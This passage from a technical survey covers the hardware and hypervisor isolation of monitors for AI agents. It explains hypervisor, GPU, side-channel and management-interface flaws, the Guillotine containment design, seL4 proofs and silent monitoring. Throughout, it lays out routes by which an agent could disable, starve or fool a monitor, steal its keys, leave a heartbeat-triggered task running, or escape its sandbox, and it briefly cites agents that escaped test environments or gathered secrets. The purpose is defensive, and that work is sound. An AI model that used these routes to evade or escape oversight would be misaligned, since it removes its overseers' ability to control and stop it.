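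Marchand and colleagues report that large AI service providers typically use gVisor or microVMs, while many open-source agents and local developer tools still run in standard containers. They also cite advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that a hypervisor should be the minimum, with a container inside the virtual machine to remove unnecessary rights. In that setup, an attacker who exploits a kernel flaw in the guest can still disable a monitor there, but needs another flaw to reach one on the host.

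## Attack surface that remains when the monitor is in the hypervisor

An agent in a virtual machine cannot make system calls to the host kernel, so it cannot reach most of the flaws that threaten a kernel monitor. But the virtual machine still gets its disk, network connection, memory and processor time from host software or from hardware it shares with the host. To attack a monitor on the host, the agent needs a flaw in that software or hardware, or access to the tools that administrators use.

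| What the guest may reach | What handles it | Example | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual devices | a host process or the hypervisor | VMware's virtual network adapter, 2026 | 9.3 |
| Packets that the guest sends | the host kernel's networking code | PwnEscape, 2026 | 8.8 or 9.3 |
| Memory management | the hypervisor | Januscape, 2026 | 7.8 or 8.8 |
| Caches and branch predictors | the processor | VMScape, 2025 | – |
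| A physical device assigned to the guest | the device and the IOMMU | a graphics processor | – |
| The management network | the administrators' interface | VMware vCenter, 2026 | 9.8 |

Where the table gives two scores, different organizations rated the same flaw.

Exploiting most of the software flaws in this section requires administrator rights in the guest. An agent in a virtual machine may well have those rights. If its task does not need them, the operator can run it as an ordinary user, and an attacker first has to find a flaw in the guest kernel.

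### Virtual devices

A virtual disk or network card is a program on the host that behaves like hardware. When the guest saves a file:

1. The guest kernel's driver writes a request into memory that the host can also read. The request states where the data is, how long it is and where on the disk it should go.
2. The driver notifies the device, which usually causes a VM exit.
3. Host code reads the request and checks that the addresses and lengths are valid.
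4. It copies the data and reports that the write is complete.

Every number in the request comes from the guest. If step 3 omits a check, the host may read or write memory that doesn't belong to the guest. The guest can also change the request after the check, so the host has to copy the request before checking it, as the kernel does with file paths.

In July 2026, Broadcom, which owns VMware, fixed a missing limit of this type in the virtual network adapter of ESX, its server hypervisor. According to The Hacker News' *Three Critical VMware Flaws Allow Auth Bypass, Code Execution, and VM Escape* (2026), an administrator in the guest could use the flaw to run code on the host. Broadcom rated it 9.3 and had found no evidence of attacks.

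The outcome of an attack also depends on the privileges of the process that provides the virtual device. In November 2026, Broadcom announced a flaw in a virtual USB controller that several of its products share. Mynavi News' *VMware製品に新たな脆弱性23件、深刻度は最大9.8 認証回避や任意のコード実行の恐れ* (2026) reports a severity of up to 9.3. On Workstation and Fusion, the desktop products, an administrator in the guest could use the flaw to run code on the host. On ESX, according to PCQuest's *VMware's 23 security flaws reveal the cost of centralised infrastructure* (2026), the same flaw leaves the attacker confined to the sandbox around the virtual machine's process. The attacker would need a second flaw to escape the sandbox and reach a monitor elsewhere on the host.

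The simplest defence is to give the guest fewer virtual devices. An agent that edits code needs a disk and a connection, but no USB controller, sound card or display. Firecracker supplies only a few devices for this reason, but even a small set can have flaws in its code. The AWS bulletin *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes a flaw in Firecracker's PCI transport, an optional way of connecting virtual devices to the guest. An administrator in the guest could crash the Firecracker process or potentially run code on the host. The flaw did not affect operators who had left PCI transport off.

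A crash alone does limited damage to a monitor's purpose, because it ends the agent's guest along with the devices. A monitor in a separate process keeps running. A crash of the host kernel, however, also stops the monitor and every other guest on the machine.

### Januscape

Some guests run virtual machines of their own, which is called nested virtualization. An agent might need this to test an operating system image. Nested virtualization makes memory management much more complicated.

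An ordinary guest's addresses go through two translations, both in hardware. An inner guest's addresses need three, because its memory belongs to the outer guest, whose memory belongs to the host. The processor can do only two, so KVM merges the last two into a "shadow" table. Suppose the outer guest's table maps the inner guest's page 40 to page 512, and the host's table maps 512 to host page 3,200,512. The shadow table then maps 40 directly to 3,200,512. Whenever the outer guest changes an entry in its table, KVM has to find and remove every shadow entry that depends on the old one.

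Januscape (CVE-2026-53359) was an error in this bookkeeping. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53359*, KVM could keep using memory it had already released, which could crash the host or potentially let a guest run code on it. Root.cz's *Januscape* dates the faulty code to August 2010. Hyunwoo Kim, who found the flaw, says he has an unpublished exploit that takes over the host. It works on Intel and AMD processors and does not rely on QEMU or any other user-mode host process, so restricting that process would not have stopped it.

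Red Hat gives the flaw a severity score of 7.8, while the official CVE record lists 8.8. The scores differ only because Red Hat rates the difficulty of an attack as high and the CVE record lists it as low.

An attacker needs administrator rights in the guest, and the host must offer that guest nested virtualization. Most guests never use the shadow tables because the hardware does both address translations. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted by SC Media, thinks that is why the shadow-table code went 16 years with minimal review.

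Kernel developers merged the fix on 19 June 2026, and updates are available for seven supported kernel series. Operators who cannot update yet can turn off nested virtualization. Current versions of Linux normally enable it by default, but Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7 does not.

Developers had recently worked on the same code. Two Amazon employees, Alexander Bulekov and Fred Griffoul, had found a similar flaw by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs. *Re: KVM shadow EPT stale rmap use-after-free* (Obenour, 2026) quotes the March 2026 announcement. *CVE-2026-53359 Detail*, the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), explains that an earlier fix for the shadow tables had left "a similar hole", which became known as Januscape.

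Another flaw followed in November. TecAdmin's *CVE-2026-99312 KVM Escape & NoisyTCP CVE-2026-99288* describes an error in KVM's nested virtualization on AMD processors, with the same two scores as Januscape, 8.8 and 7.8. In a test on a DigitalOcean cloud host, researchers used a guest to read about 127 GB of the host's memory and make a controlled 32-byte change. An attacker who can choose where to write could change a monitor's decision from "refuse" to "allow" with far fewer bytes. This flaw also came from an incomplete fix, made in 2022.

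Three flaws within a year, two of them left over from earlier fixes, are a good reason to turn off nested virtualization for any guest that contains an agent. A customer who rents a virtual machine and runs agents in microVMs inside it needs nesting, but an agent in one of those microVMs would have to take over the outer machine before it could use a flaw like Januscape. The customer can leave nesting on in the outer machine and turn it off in the microVMs.

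### PwnEscape

In August 2026, the cloud company Vercel offered up to $1 million to researchers who could break out of its sandbox. Its chief executive described the challenge as a response to incidents in which AI agents had escaped from test environments. Vercel's design resembles the monitors that check a guest's outside connections. According to ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox*, each sandbox is a Firecracker microVM with a container inside it, and Vercel treats the microVM as the security boundary. A firewall on the host checks outgoing connections and adds access keys, so the keys never enter the guest.

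Paulos Yibelo of the security company pwn.ai found PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999), a flaw that lets a guest read and change the host's memory. The Australian technology news site iTnews reports that the flaw is in the host kernel's IPv4 networking code. The flaw is not in Firecracker or KVM.

With most virtual network cards, the guest's driver puts a packet into shared memory, and the host passes it to a TAP interface, a network port that exists only in software. The host kernel then treats it much like a packet from a physical card, reading the headers, applying the firewall's rules and sending the packet on. The flaw was in how the host handled the guest's instructions about work still to be done on the packet, such as calculating a checksum.

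The Linux kernel's CVE team scored the flaw 9.3 (critical). Red Hat, Amazon and SUSE scored it 8.8 because they assumed that an attacker needs some privileges in the guest. The difference doesn't matter in practice if the agent is already an administrator in the guest.

The flaw affects operators who run their own KVM hosts and give guests this type of network card. Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud* reports that Vercel confirmed a leak of host memory on its production machines, while the full takeover happened only on the researchers' own machines. Clubic knew of no malicious use. Gerke's *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel* puts the leak at about 32 bytes per packet. That is the length of a 256-bit encryption key, although an attacker cannot target a key with each packet.

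The fix entered Linux's networking code on 8 October 2026 and the main kernel on 14 October. It rejects certain instructions from the guest. Developers also plan a broader check of the information that comes with each packet. Operators have to install the new kernel on the host and restart the host, because the problem can't be fixed from inside a guest.

AWS announced on 15 October that its EC2, Lambda and Fargate services were not affected and that customers did not need to do anything. The statement covers only the virtual machines that AWS runs. Vercel, where the leak occurred, rents whole physical machines from EC2 and runs Firecracker on them itself. A customer with the same set-up still has to update the host kernel.

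The sources also disagree on how old the flaw is. AWS lists kernel versions 4.4 to 6.18 as affected, but Gerke reports that kernel developers traced the error to version 2.6.27, from 2008, and also fixed it in version 7.2. AWS's range is therefore probably too narrow for judging whether other Linux systems are safe.

#### What the jailer would have changed

For the demonstration, Yibelo ran Firecracker directly as administrator, without its "jailer". The jailer is a companion program that starts Firecracker under an unprivileged account, limits it to a small part of the file system, and filters its system calls. Production systems are supposed to use the jailer, which AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) calls "a second line of defense" in case someone escapes from the microVM.

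With the jailer, an attacker who took control of the Firecracker process would not have gained administrator rights on the host straight away, and could not have used the process to signal a monitor under another account or open its files. But the host kernel enforces all the jailer's restrictions, and the flaw was in that kernel. A guest that can change the host's memory may not need the Firecracker process at all. The jailer would have made the demonstrated takeover harder, but nobody has shown that it would have prevented all other takeovers.

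The jailer can also have flaws. In January 2026, the AWS bulletin that describes the jailer's purpose disclosed one that could allow files on the host to be overwritten.

#### More than the hypervisor has to be trusted

With KVM, any flaw in the host kernel that the guest can trigger threatens the monitor, as it would if the monitor were in an ordinary kernel module. PwnEscape shows that the guest could have read the host's memory even if KVM and Firecracker had been free of errors. The software part of the trusted computing base therefore includes more than KVM and Firecracker, although descriptions of hypervisor security often count only the hypervisor as trusted code.

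The virtual machine greatly reduces the risk. Copy Fail, the flaw in the kernel's encryption interface, can be reached only through a system call that a guest cannot make to the host. To attack the host, the guest has to find errors in the code that handles its requests, which is a small part of the kernel. That part grows with every device and service the operator connects.

The guest in Tracekit Box has a virtual socket instead of a network card, and a program on the host opens the outside connections. The guest therefore never sends the host kernel a finished packet and cannot reach the code with the PwnEscape flaw. The virtual socket's own code may contain other flaws, but there is less of it to check.

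Host programs that serve the guest are also part of the trusted computing base. Docker Sandboxes runs coding agents in microVMs and keeps their access keys in a proxy on the host. According to PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk*, the proxy did not properly enforce the list of destinations a developer had approved. A modified third-party add-on could therefore make the proxy send a key to the wrong server without escaping the microVM. The flaw affected keys for 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub, and Docker fixed it on 30 November 2026.

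### Graphics processors and the IOMMU

A host can also give a guest direct control of a physical device (passthrough). The guest's own driver then operates the device, and most of its commands reach the hardware without a VM exit.

For AI workloads, the device is usually a GPU. A model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 140 GB, most of the memory of two 80 GB GPUs, and the inference server reads those weights for every token it produces. With passthrough, the server runs almost as fast as it would without a virtual machine.

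A GPU or network card under a guest's control can write to main memory without going through the processor's page tables, so the host relies on the IOMMU, which limits devices' access to memory. If a guest instructs its GPU to write to the monitor's memory, the IOMMU blocks the write because none of its entries map to that memory.

| Risk | Does the IOMMU prevent it? |
|---|---|
| The GPU writes to the monitor's memory | yes, if the host has configured it correctly |
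| The GPU changes the guest's own memory, including the guest kernel | no |
| The next guest finds data that the last one left in GPU memory | no; the host has to have the memory cleared |
| Altered firmware stays on the device | no; the device has to verify its own firmware |
| Two devices exchange data directly | only if the connection between them sends the traffic through the IOMMU |
| The GPU keeps working after the monitor pauses the guest | no |

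The second row applies to a monitor that runs inside the guest and is protected by the hypervisor. The hypervisor's page tables stop the guest kernel from writing to the monitor's pages, but the GPU does not use those tables. If the IOMMU allows the GPU to reach all the guest's memory, the GPU can write to the monitor's pages too. The host therefore also has to leave those pages out of the GPU's IOMMU table.

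The last row concerns the monitor's ability to stop a model. Pausing a guest stops its virtual processors, but the GPU continues any work it has already received. It may also keep writing results into the guest's memory, so a copy the monitor makes during the pause can be inconsistent. To stop the computation, the host has to reset the GPU or cut its power. Removing the GPU's entries from the IOMMU is a quicker way to block its access to main memory, although the GPU may continue calculating.

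Passthrough also hides activity from a monitor on the host, which can't inspect the guest's commands to the GPU as it could with a virtual device. If the device is a network card, the guest's packets also bypass the host's firewall. Bypassing the host would have kept the packets away from the code with the PwnEscape flaw, but it also removes the main check on an agent's connections. A separate firewall outside the machine would have to replace the host's.

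Alex Zenla, the founder of Edera, told LinuxInsider that GPU security is a decade behind CPU security. She pointed out that many GPU drivers are large, closed-source programs with full kernel privileges, so a bug in one can expose all the host kernel's memory. This is a good argument against sharing the host's GPU with containers, but it applies less to passthrough, which moves the driver into the guest, where a bug threatens the guest kernel first. The argument still applies when several guests share one GPU through a driver on the host. Zenla's company sells GPU isolation, and she gave no measurements for the ten-year gap.

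### Caches and branch predictors

Guest and host run on the same processor, which can leak data between them even if the host's software has no errors. The processor keeps recently used data in caches, which are much faster than main memory. Its branch predictors predict what a program will do next so that the processor can start on it early. When a prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result, but the data it fetched may stay in the cache. Another program can sometimes work out what that data was by measuring how long its own memory accesses take.

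These leaks reveal information but do not let the agent change the monitor. They matter if the monitor holds a secret, such as the key that signs its heartbeat or its records.

VMScape, which researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in September 2025, let a KVM guest influence branch predictions in the host process that supplies its devices, such as QEMU. It affected several generations of AMD processors, including the latest at the time, and some older Intel ones. On an AMD Zen 4, the researchers read QEMU's memory at about 32 bytes per second. At that rate, copying 1 GB would take about a year, but a 32-byte key would take about a second once the attacker knew where it was. Linux now clears the branch predictor after a guest has run and before the host process continues. Many VM exits never involve that process, so the added work is usually small.

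A monitor built into QEMU would have had its keys in the memory that VMScape exposed. It is therefore safer to keep the keys out of the process that runs the virtual machine.

Zenla recommends assigning each customer's guest to its own processor cores, which prevents leaks through caches and predictors that belong to a single core. This separation would not have stopped VMScape, because a guest's virtual processor is a thread of the host process and the two take turns on the same core. Cores also usually share a larger cache, so some leaks between them remain possible. A monitor benefits most if its process runs on cores that no guest uses, which also keeps guests from taking its processor time.

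Many processors can run two threads on one core at the same time, which Intel calls hyperthreading. If one thread belongs to the agent's guest and the other to the monitor, they use the core's caches simultaneously, and there is no switch between them at which the kernel could clear those caches. An operator can turn hyperthreading off or have Linux let only threads from the same group share a core. Either can reduce how much work the machine does.

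A newer flaw works in the opposite direction, from host to guest. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports that researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center could run code inside a confidential virtual machine from a host they controlled. AMD rated the flaw's severity as medium (4.6) because the attacker must already be an administrator of the host. An agent in an ordinary guest gains nothing from it. But StackWarp breaks the protection that 00SEVen relies on, since 00SEVen puts its inspecting program inside an AMD confidential machine because the operator may not trust the host. AMD released processor updates for its main server lines in 2025, and one of the researchers also advises turning off hyperthreading for confidential machines with especially high requirements.

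### Firmware and management controllers

Firmware can read and change the hypervisor's memory because it runs at a more privileged level. A guest normally has no direct access to the firmware, but an attacker who has taken over the host may be able to alter it and so keep their access even after the hypervisor is reinstalled. Secure boot and signed firmware updates make this harder by checking where the code came from, but signed firmware can still contain errors.

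Most servers also have a management controller, a small computer on the main board with its own processor, software and often its own network connection. It keeps running when the server is off so that staff can repair the machine remotely. Anyone who can log in to it can cut the server's power, which stops both the agent and the monitor. They can also start the server from another disk, which is more dangerous because the system on that disk can run the same guests without the monitor.

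Neither action requires a flaw, so the controller needs its own network, with no route from any guest, and a password that is not stored anywhere the agent can read. The password needs this protection because agents may collect stored secrets, as they did in the OpenAI incident.

### The administrators' interface

Large installations manage all their hosts from one program, such as VMware's vCenter. An administrator logged in to it can shut down, copy or delete any virtual machine, including one that contains a monitor. The host will carry out these commands even if it can withstand every attack from its guests.

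An attacker can get this access with a stolen password or through a flaw in the login. Between July and late November 2026, Broadcom fixed three flaws that let attackers bypass vCenter's login, according to iTnews' *VMware fixes third vCenter auth bypass days after patching exploited flaw* (2026). At least two of them had a severity score of 9.8. A group that Google's researchers suspect of working for China had exploited the second. The group's tool ran in early September on a server that already had the July fix, more than two months before the second fix came out. Strong passwords and additional login codes do not help when the flaw is in the service that checks them, as PCQuest notes. Installing the fix does not remove accounts that an intruder has already created.

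The same November announcement covered two flaws, both rated 9.8, in a storage service on ESX hosts. Anyone who could reach the host over the network could use them to run code on it. For one version, Broadcom suggested blocking the service with a firewall until the update was in place. An agent's guest should have no network route to vCenter or to the hosts' own management addresses, even if its task involves other internal services.

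Severity scores are a poor guide to how much a flaw harms monitoring. One flaw that Broadcom fixed in July scored only 2.7, but it let a malicious administrator carry out certain operations on ESX without leaving a log entry. This may be more serious than a crash for an operator who relies on that log to find out who stopped a monitor. An independent record helps, such as a separate system's log of every heartbeat it receives. Host administrators should not be able to change that record.

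### Smaller hypervisors

An operator can choose a hypervisor with much less code instead of restricting a complete Linux host. A type 1 hypervisor, such as Xen, runs directly on the hardware and does little more than divide up memory and processor time. Device drivers and networking code run in a separate virtual machine. If that machine had a flaw like PwnEscape, a guest could take over its network functions but would not automatically be able to write to the hypervisor's memory.

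Edera uses a type 1 hypervisor for GPUs. Zenla says in an interview that it configures the IOMMU itself and keeps QEMU out of the path between guest and GPU, which leaves "a very small attack surface". This is plausible because QEMU emulates many kinds of old and new hardware, but Zenla doesn't say how much code remains.

The benefit also depends on what the separate virtual machine is allowed to do. In many Xen installations, one Linux system both runs the drivers and manages the other guests. An attacker who takes over that system through a network driver can then shut down the monitor's virtual machine with an ordinary command. The operator has to run drivers and management in separate virtual machines to get the full benefit.

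### Patching the host

A new host kernel normally takes effect only after a restart, which interrupts every guest on the machine. Some systems can replace faulty code while they run. VMware has such a feature, but according to Mynavi News, the November fixes for ESX do not support it. After PwnEscape, the hosting company Netcup began restarting its servers, while its competitor Hetzner first installed a temporary filter built with eBPF. Such a filter can allow a host to delay the restart if the dangerous input is easy to recognize, but the host still needs the new kernel.

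Operators usually move running guests to another host before restarting the one they are on. If a company has 100 hosts, can take five out of service at a time, and needs an hour to empty and restart each group, restarting all of them takes 20 hours. Guests that use a GPU through passthrough often cannot move while running, because the host cannot copy the GPU's internal state, so the operator has to schedule downtime for inference servers.

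Administrators can't patch a host until a fix is available for its system. Developers released corrected kernels for the November flaw in AMD nested virtualization on the 17th. Eight days later, Debian 13 had the fix, but Debian 12 and every affected Ubuntu release were still vulnerable. In late November, ESX 9.0 still lacked fixes for two flaws in how it protects the host's settings and checks signatures. Administrators can remove the AMD risk immediately by turning off nested virtualization. The reports list no similarly simple remedy for the ESX flaws, so the remaining option is to limit access to the host.

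A restart can also leave the agent's programs unobserved for a few seconds if the host starts its guests automatically before the monitor loads. The host should start the guests only after the monitor has blocked a test action.

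## Separate processors and physical cut-offs

A monitor on the host still shares hardware with the agent's guest. VMScape leaked data through the processor's branch predictors, and PwnEscape gave a guest access to the host's memory. A designer can instead give the monitor a separate processor and memory that the agent never uses. This also stops the agent from taking processor time from the monitor.

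### Copilot and later coprocessors

*Copilot* (Petroni, Fraser and colleagues, 2004) ran a monitor on a card that plugged into the host and had its own processor. The card read the host's memory without help from the host's kernel and sent its reports over a separate link to an administrator's laptop.

While the kernel was presumably still intact, the Copilot card calculated fingerprints of the kernel's code, its loaded modules and the table that lists the function for each system call. It then repeated the calculation every 30 seconds and reported any difference. In tests with 12 rootkits, which are programs that alter a system to hide an intruder, Copilot detected each one within 30 seconds of installation.

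Copilot's card competes with the host's processor for access to memory. Checks every 30 seconds reduced a web server's throughput by 0.84%, checks every 5 seconds by 3.8%, and continuous checks by 13.5%. Like any monitor that reads memory at intervals, Copilot can miss brief changes.

Copilot could not pause the host's processor or read its registers, so it could report altered code but not stop the processor from running it. It also checked only one of the kernel's many tables of function addresses. Petroni and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves many opportunities for a clever rootkit, so the perfect score is little evidence of how well Copilot would detect an intruder who knows how it works.

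The card also depended on the host for its slot and could not work while the host kept resetting its devices. The laptop could therefore poll the card regularly to check that it was still responding, which was an early use of a heartbeat between separate machines.

Later designs address other weaknesses. Chevalier, Villatel and colleagues (2018) modified code on the main processor, such as firmware, so that it reports its behaviour to an isolated coprocessor. This narrows the semantic gap, but the monitor then depends on reports from the code it watches. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Coprocessor-Based Introspection Framework Via Intel Management Engine*, used a coprocessor already in the machine, so no extra card is needed.

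### Guillotine's two kinds of core

*Guillotine*, a workshop paper by James Mickens, Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali, proposes a complete machine for running an AI model that may try to escape. It adds the control over the main processor that Copilot lacked. Model cores run the model's software, and hypervisor cores run only the monitoring software. Each kind has its own caches and main memory, and no wiring connects a model core to the hypervisor's memory, so the design does not need nested page tables to keep the model out.

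Control wires run in the other direction. A hypervisor core can:

- pause a model core, inspect and change its registers, and resume it or run it one instruction at a time
- read and write the memory of a paused model core
- set watchpoints on chosen code or memory addresses
- clear the core's caches and predictors, where a model might hide data
- fix which memory pages contain executable code
- switch off a paused core.

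Locking the executable pages is supposed to keep a model from adding code to improve itself. It would also prevent a coding agent from running newly compiled programs on a model core. A script in an interpreted language could still run, because the processor treats it as data.

Model cores cannot operate devices. A request to a disk, a network card or a GPU goes through these steps:

1. The model's software writes the request into a small region of memory that both kinds of core can reach, and sends an interrupt to a hypervisor core.
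2. The hypervisor core's interrupt controller limits the rate of these interrupts, so a flood of them cannot keep the core from its other work.
3. The hypervisor core examines the request. If the request is acceptable, the hypervisor core operates the device itself.
4. It writes the result into the shared region and interrupts the model core.

Every device request is therefore checked synchronously, which fits Anderson's requirement that the check always be invoked. But the shared region is still an attack surface, because the hypervisor, like a virtual device, has to interpret data that the model wrote.

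Guillotine's security certificate also identifies it to other computers as a system that may be running a dangerous model. It refuses connections from other Guillotine machines to keep models from improving one another.

### Six levels and seven administrators

The design has six levels of isolation, and the last three rely on physical switches or destruction.

| Level | Effect | What it takes to return |
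|---|---|---|
| Standard | the model uses its devices, subject to the normal checks | – |
| Probation | the hypervisor restricts inputs or outputs, or logs more | a vote |
| Severed | the model has no devices, but its cores stay on for inspection | a vote |
| Offline | all cores lose power, and switches disconnect the cables | a vote and reconnection |
| Decapitation | as offline, but with physical damage to the cables | a vote and new cables |
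| Immolation | fire, flooding or other means destroy the hardware | a new installation |

Seven administrators control the isolation level from a separate console with its own wiring to the hypervisor cores. Three of them can tighten it, but relaxing it takes five. The hypervisor's software can move to a stricter level by itself but never to a looser one.

To have its isolation relaxed, a model would have to deceive or corrupt five administrators. It would also need five to prevent a tightening, because with only four on its side, the other three could still act. If each administrator independently has a 10% chance of voting wrongly, the probability that at least *k* do so is

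P(at least k) = Σ C(7, i) × 0.1ⁱ × 0.9⁷⁻ⁱ, for i from k to 7

This gives 2.6% for three administrators and 0.02% for five, so a mistaken tightening is about 150 times as likely as a mistaken relaxation. This bias is sensible for the reversible levels. But Mickens and colleagues set the same threshold of three votes for every tightening, including the destruction of the data centre, for which an operator would probably want more votes. The calculation also assumes that the administrators err independently, but one persuasive message could mislead several of them.

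The hypervisor cores and the console exchange heartbeats, and the machine goes offline if either side stops receiving them. The hypervisor also goes offline after an unexpected hardware error or a failed check of its own software. A software heartbeat needs a supervisor program to stop the agent, while Guillotine can disconnect the power.

The paper does not specify how often the heartbeats come, or whether they show that the monitor works or only that a core is running. Going offline erases the contents of ordinary memory, so the severed level is better if investigators need to examine the model.

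### What remains unbuilt and unmeasured

*Guillotine* reports no prototype or measurements, and none seem to have appeared since. *Governed MCP* (2026), a paper on checking agents' tool calls in the kernel, still describes Guillotine as a proposal. Guillotine's design needs processors with separate buses for the two kinds of core, but *Governed MCP* wrongly states that it runs on ordinary processors with virtualization features.

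Mickens and colleagues treat the detector, which decides whether the model is misbehaving, as a "black box", although the whole system depends on its decisions. They suggest several candidates, including detectors that check prompts and answers and detectors that examine the model's internal calculations and alter or interrupt them. The hardware ensures that the detector receives its data and that its verdict takes effect. If the detector classifies a harmful request as harmless, the hypervisor core carries out the request.

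The delay in reaching the GPUs could decide whether the design is practical. GPUs do most of a model's calculations, but in Guillotine the model can reach them only through the hypervisor. Suppose a model has 80 layers and sends ten GPU commands per layer, or 800 for each token. In the 2009 tests by Sharif and colleagues, a call into a second virtual machine took about 5 µs. At that rate, the checks would add 4 ms per token, or 20% if a token otherwise takes 20 ms. The software could combine many commands into one request, which would reduce the delay but give the hypervisor more to examine each time.

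A detector that examines the model's internal calculations needs more data. A model with 80 layers, each producing 8,192 two-byte values per token, generates about 1.3 MB per token. Copying that much is easy, but to change a layer's values in time, the detector would have to analyse them before the next layer starts. Large models also run on several GPUs, which usually exchange data over direct links. The paper requires the hypervisor to monitor all interactions between model and devices, but does not explain how it would handle this traffic.

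The operator has little commercial reason to accept these costs. *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor* (Schneier, 2025) presents the design as a response to AI safety policies that lack robust technical enforcement, and proposes laws that would require dangerous models to run on such machines. Inspectors would check the hardware and the cut-offs in person, and companies that complied would face less legal liability if something still went wrong.

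### What formal proof adds

Mickens and colleagues also want a formal proof that the hypervisor's software is correct. The best evidence for what this would involve comes from seL4, whose kernel has only 10,000–12,000 lines of code. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, describes three connected proofs:

- The C code does what the specification requires.
- The compiled program does the same as the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.
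- The specification enforces the system's access rules: a program cannot change another's data, read its secrets or take its resources without permission.

These proofs rule out whole classes of errors that testing could miss, such as writing past the end of a memory buffer. They come closer than any tiger team could to meeting Anderson's third requirement, that the check be small enough to analyze completely.

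The proofs are also relevant to whether an agent can starve a monitor of memory or processor time. When a program's request to seL4 needs kernel memory, the program must supply that memory from its own share, so it cannot exhaust the kernel's. A newer configuration can limit each task's processor time, for example to 2 µs in every 10 µs. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, engineers have proved this configuration correct on RISC-V, an open processor design, and will extend the proof to 64-bit Arm.

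The first correctness proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C. The collection of proofs has since grown to well over a million lines. Heiser reports that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so doubling the specification takes about four times the work. Verifying Linux, with its tens of millions of lines, is therefore far from feasible. Changes to verified code also require new proof work. Early in the project, one change to less than 5% of the code required about a person-year of it.

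The proofs also depend on assumptions, which the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out. Several matter for a machine that runs AI models.

| Assumption or limit | Consequence for a monitor |
|---|---|
| The processor works as its specification describes | a hardware fault can defeat the protection |
| About 340 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct | errors there can affect the whole kernel |
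| No device writes to memory directly, or every device that does behaves correctly | GPUs and network cards write to memory directly |
| The kernel runs on one core | AI servers have dozens |
| The proofs do not cover timing | secrets can leak through caches |

The row on devices is the most serious, because an inference server needs GPUs. An IOMMU can confine them, but the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* states that none of the verified versions covers it. The x86 virtualization code is also unverified, and developers have found errors in it. A typical AI server that ran seL4 would therefore fall outside the proofs in at least three ways. Some of this may change. Heiser reports that a multicore version is in progress, and a company called Neutrality is building a hosting platform that extends the proofs to customers' virtual machines.

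According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional error in the verified code since the first proof in 2009. The known errors have all been outside the scope of the proofs. *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (seL4 Foundation, 2026) describes a flaw in cache maintenance on 32-bit Arm that could crash the kernel. Upgrading fixes it. Version 17.0.0 fixed more such errors, several of which Anthropic had reported. Heiser's claim that a verified kernel cannot crash is therefore true only as long as the proofs' assumptions hold.

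AI may reduce the effort of formal verification. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) is about using AI agents to verify xv6, a small teaching kernel. A separate program can check a finished proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it, but people still have to make sure the specification describes what they want. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that it may be possible to verify a lightweight hypervisor for AI workloads. Neither would solve the problem of Guillotine's detector, because nobody has a mathematical definition of misbehaviour to verify it against.

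### One-way channels and independent stops

A monitor that sends information back to the agent can change the behaviour it is meant to observe. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, November 2026), an article from Australia's research agency CSIRO, proposes "silent monitoring" for tests of AI agents. Records of the agent's actions, tool calls and network traffic leave through a one-way channel. The monitor does not question the agent, change its inputs or rewards, or store findings where the agent could read them. If the monitor finds a reason to stop the test, separate controls outside the agent's sandbox do so without waiting for the agent to respond.

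Lu does not prescribe any hardware for the channel. One option is a data diode, a link with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so nothing can travel back. The monitor then cannot acknowledge records or signal the sender to slow down, so the sender should number the records to let the monitor detect gaps. The sender also has to be outside the controlled process, for example on Guillotine's hypervisor cores, because an agent that controlled the sender could omit records.

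Controls that block actions cannot be completely hidden, because the agent can infer from each refusal that a control exists. Lu therefore keeps fixed rules at an outer boundary and lets the monitor observe what happens inside it. If an agent escapes an inner sandbox but is still within that boundary, the evaluators may let it continue so that they can see what it does next. The fixed rules can be simple, because blocking internet access, for example, does not require analyzing the agent's plan.

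Stopping an agent may leave other work running, as happened when Claude Code left a background task behind. Lu's shutdown controller keeps a record of everything the agent starts or delegates. It cancels this work and withdraws the agent's access rights, and then an independent program checks that nothing is still running. The method works only if the record is complete, and the article gives no measurements.

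An agent can also use a heartbeat for its own purposes. In one of Lu's examples, a program starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. The controller has to disable that task before it stops the agent. Guillotine's automatic cut-off would leave no time for this, so a program on another machine would lose the signal and start the task. Delaying the cut-off would let an agent that is already doing harm continue. The outer boundary therefore has to keep the agent from starting work on other machines, because even destroying the agent's hardware cannot recall data it has already sent.
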